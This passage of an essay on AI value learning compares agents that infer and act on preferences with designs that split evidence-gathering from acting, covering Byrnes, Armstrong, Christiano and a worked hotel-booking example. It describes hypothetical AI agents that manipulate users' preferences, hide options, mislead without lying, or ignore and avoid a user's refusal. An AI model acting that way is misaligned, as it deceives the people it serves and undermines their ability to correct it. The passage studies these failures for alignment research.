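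Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products. The shopper could see one attribute of each product. The assistant could see another attribute of some of them and could hide products from the shopper. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice for the shopper. With a more rational shopper, hiding too many products wasted the shopper's own information. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing.

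Separation removes the acting agent's incentive to stage a false choice, because that incentive comes from valuing evidence about preferences. The first incentive remains, because an agent with a fixed estimate of what the user wants would still shorten the list or withhold the manual if this led to better results by its estimate. The incentive to stage a false choice moves to the gathering module if designers reward that module for informative answers and let it control what people see.

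### Explaining without caring about the conclusion

The strictest forms of separation leave an agent with nothing to gain from what people end up wanting. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks this fits our ordinary idea of not being manipulative and "has a lot going for it". But he rejects it for the machines he studies, which would work somewhat like human brains.

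Byrnes thinks the most important use of such a machine is to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a better example or a clearer order, which requires caring whether the listener understands. Byrnes thinks a machine that didn't care would be incomprehensible and unhelpful. But what people believe affects what they want, so a machine that works hard to change their beliefs also influences their desires.

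The objection would also apply to the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, because its training must not depend on what readers conclude. The predictor could still estimate which of two explanations a reader would understand better, but another part of the system would have to use that estimate to choose between them.

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, but not for any particular conclusion. If people understood an argument and still dismissed it because of a bias, the AI would not try further to persuade them. This would work for many questions of fact. It is harder to apply to arguments about what to value, because understanding such an argument may be enough to change someone's values.

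Another commenter would allow influence only in approved, usually short-sighted ways. For example, an AI helping to write the rules for its own behaviour could explain the relevant considerations, but it shouldn't choose its words for their effect on the finished rules. If it expected a bad result, it could leave a note explaining why. The commenter admitted that this restriction would make some explanations worse. The proposal resembles the short-sighted training in MONA.

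A third reply concerned which changes of mind are legitimate. People often accept that their future opinions will be better than their present ones and would adopt them now if they knew them, but they don't feel this way about opinions they would form while drunk or deceived. Many people refuse heroin even though they know that trying it would make them want more, because they reject the process that would produce the desire. The commenter suggested training a fast AI to predict where a slow and trustworthy process of human reflection would lead. Deciding which processes count as trustworthy would remain difficult.

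Other commenters saw dangers in a machine that is eager to explain. A machine determined to help people see the truth behaves just like one determined to make them understand a conspiracy theory it sincerely believes, and it may not be able to tell which of the two it is.

Byrnes also discusses a stopgap by the researcher Max Harms, who would penalise an AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty covers only basic values. The AI could tell you that a shop is closed, which changes your plan to go there, but it couldn't tell you harrowing stories to make you care more about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the problem, but he had no good idea how to build this abstract distinction into a machine's motives.

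### Questions that form preferences

In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong doubts that anyone can draw a line between explanation and manipulation. An honest expert and a clever manipulator both simplify, leave out details and emphasise whatever helps the listener. A machine required to tell the truth could still manipulate people by choosing the order in which it presents facts. The only difference may be whether the listener understands the situation better afterwards. But a designer who rewards better understanding is rewarding the machine for producing particular mental states, which the ban on manipulation was supposed to prevent.

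Asking questions raises the same difficulty. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong imagines the valet of an ageing billionaire who wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. The billionaire wants the valet to help him work out his criteria. If the valet asks about administrative costs, the billionaire may start to care about efficiency. If the valet asks about children in his home town, he may start to care about people close to him. Either would fit his current values, so he has no existing answer for the valet to discover.

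An assistance game assumes that the human already knows the reward function, but the billionaire doesn't. A gathering module is supposed to collect evidence without changing it, but any question it asks him partly creates his answer.

Christiano had argued against Armstrong that a fixed preference leaves nothing to manipulate. He now replied with a test that doesn't require a fixed preference. People could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it said that it wanted them to believe X, they could tell it to stop. If it hid its purpose, further questions would force it to tell increasingly elaborate lies, a much clearer sign of failure. Armstrong answered that an AI could truthfully say it was helping a billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, and still mislead him.

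Another commenter described how an AI could lead a user to a false belief without lying. The AI slightly overrates certain kinds of moral argument and presents them very clearly. The user asks every question they can think of, gets honest answers, and ends up believing something false. Small errors of this kind could build up, and if the AI always follows the user's current values, nothing would return the user to their original ones. Christiano agreed the risk was real but considered it less urgent. He pointed out that compulsory schooling and weaker family ties have also changed people's values in ways that nobody chose.

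Another reply was to judge the valet by his motives. He is manipulating the billionaire if he steers him towards administrative costs to make his own job of comparing charities easier, but helping him if he does so because he has noticed that the billionaire is frugal. Separation can remove the first motive by making the valet's reward independent of which criteria the billionaire adopts, but it can't give him the second.

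### The two approaches on the same tasks

If designers split Rob into a module that gathers evidence about Alice's preferences and an agent that acts on it, the agent has a fixed estimate that the hotel is worth 10 on average. It therefore books without asking, and Alice loses the extra 8 she would have gained from being asked. The module can recover the 8, but someone has to give it a rule for when a question is worth her time. An undivided Rob works this out itself and asks whenever the bother to Alice is less than 8. But if it underestimates how much she minds, it will ask even when that means waking her in the middle of the night.

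The undivided Rob with the confident prior ignores a "no" if 2% of answers are misleading. Splitting Rob doesn't automatically make it accept correction. If the module has the same prior and treats her answer as evidence, it would still report that the hotel is worth 2.8, and the acting agent would book. To guarantee obedience, designers must make a refusal final whatever value the module reports, and add compensation so that the acting agent has no reason to avoid hearing the refusal.

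With the guarantee, Alice loses about 0.3 on average if the confident prior is right, but gains 7.5 if the hotel is actually worth between −40 and 60 to her. Designers can't easily check the prior, so the guarantee seems worth the small possible loss. However, a fully obedient agent also obeys the toddler, and an indifferent agent won't protect the channel that carries corrections. The undivided Rob, by contrast, would give up as much as 0.5 to repair a faulty microphone that made 2% of Alice's answers misleading.

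Both kinds of agent have a reason to turn on the error messages, because a failed installation lowers either agent's score. Their incentives differ when the information might change what the user wants. If Alice would dislike the hotel once she knew about the street noise, the undivided Rob gains by telling her before she decides, but the separated acting agent gains nothing, so the module or another part of the system has to tell her.

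Separation has its clearest advantage in leaving people's preferences alone. Neth warns that an agent may gain by making people's preferences easier to satisfy, and that letting people switch it off doesn't solve this. Rob would expect 60 instead of 18 if it could persuade Alice to love the hotel as much as possible. An acting agent that scores the booking by a fixed estimate of her preferences gains nothing from persuading her.

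The agent may still change a person's values by accident, and so may the module's questions. Armstrong thinks that indifference and similar methods can at best turn an AI's manipulation of people into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". That would still be a large improvement. If each conversation moved someone's values one step, a hundred conversations with a common aim would move them a hundred steps, while a hundred independent accidents would typically move them about ten. But the accidents may not be independent. A module that phrases every question in the same slightly leading way will keep pushing people in one direction, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so.
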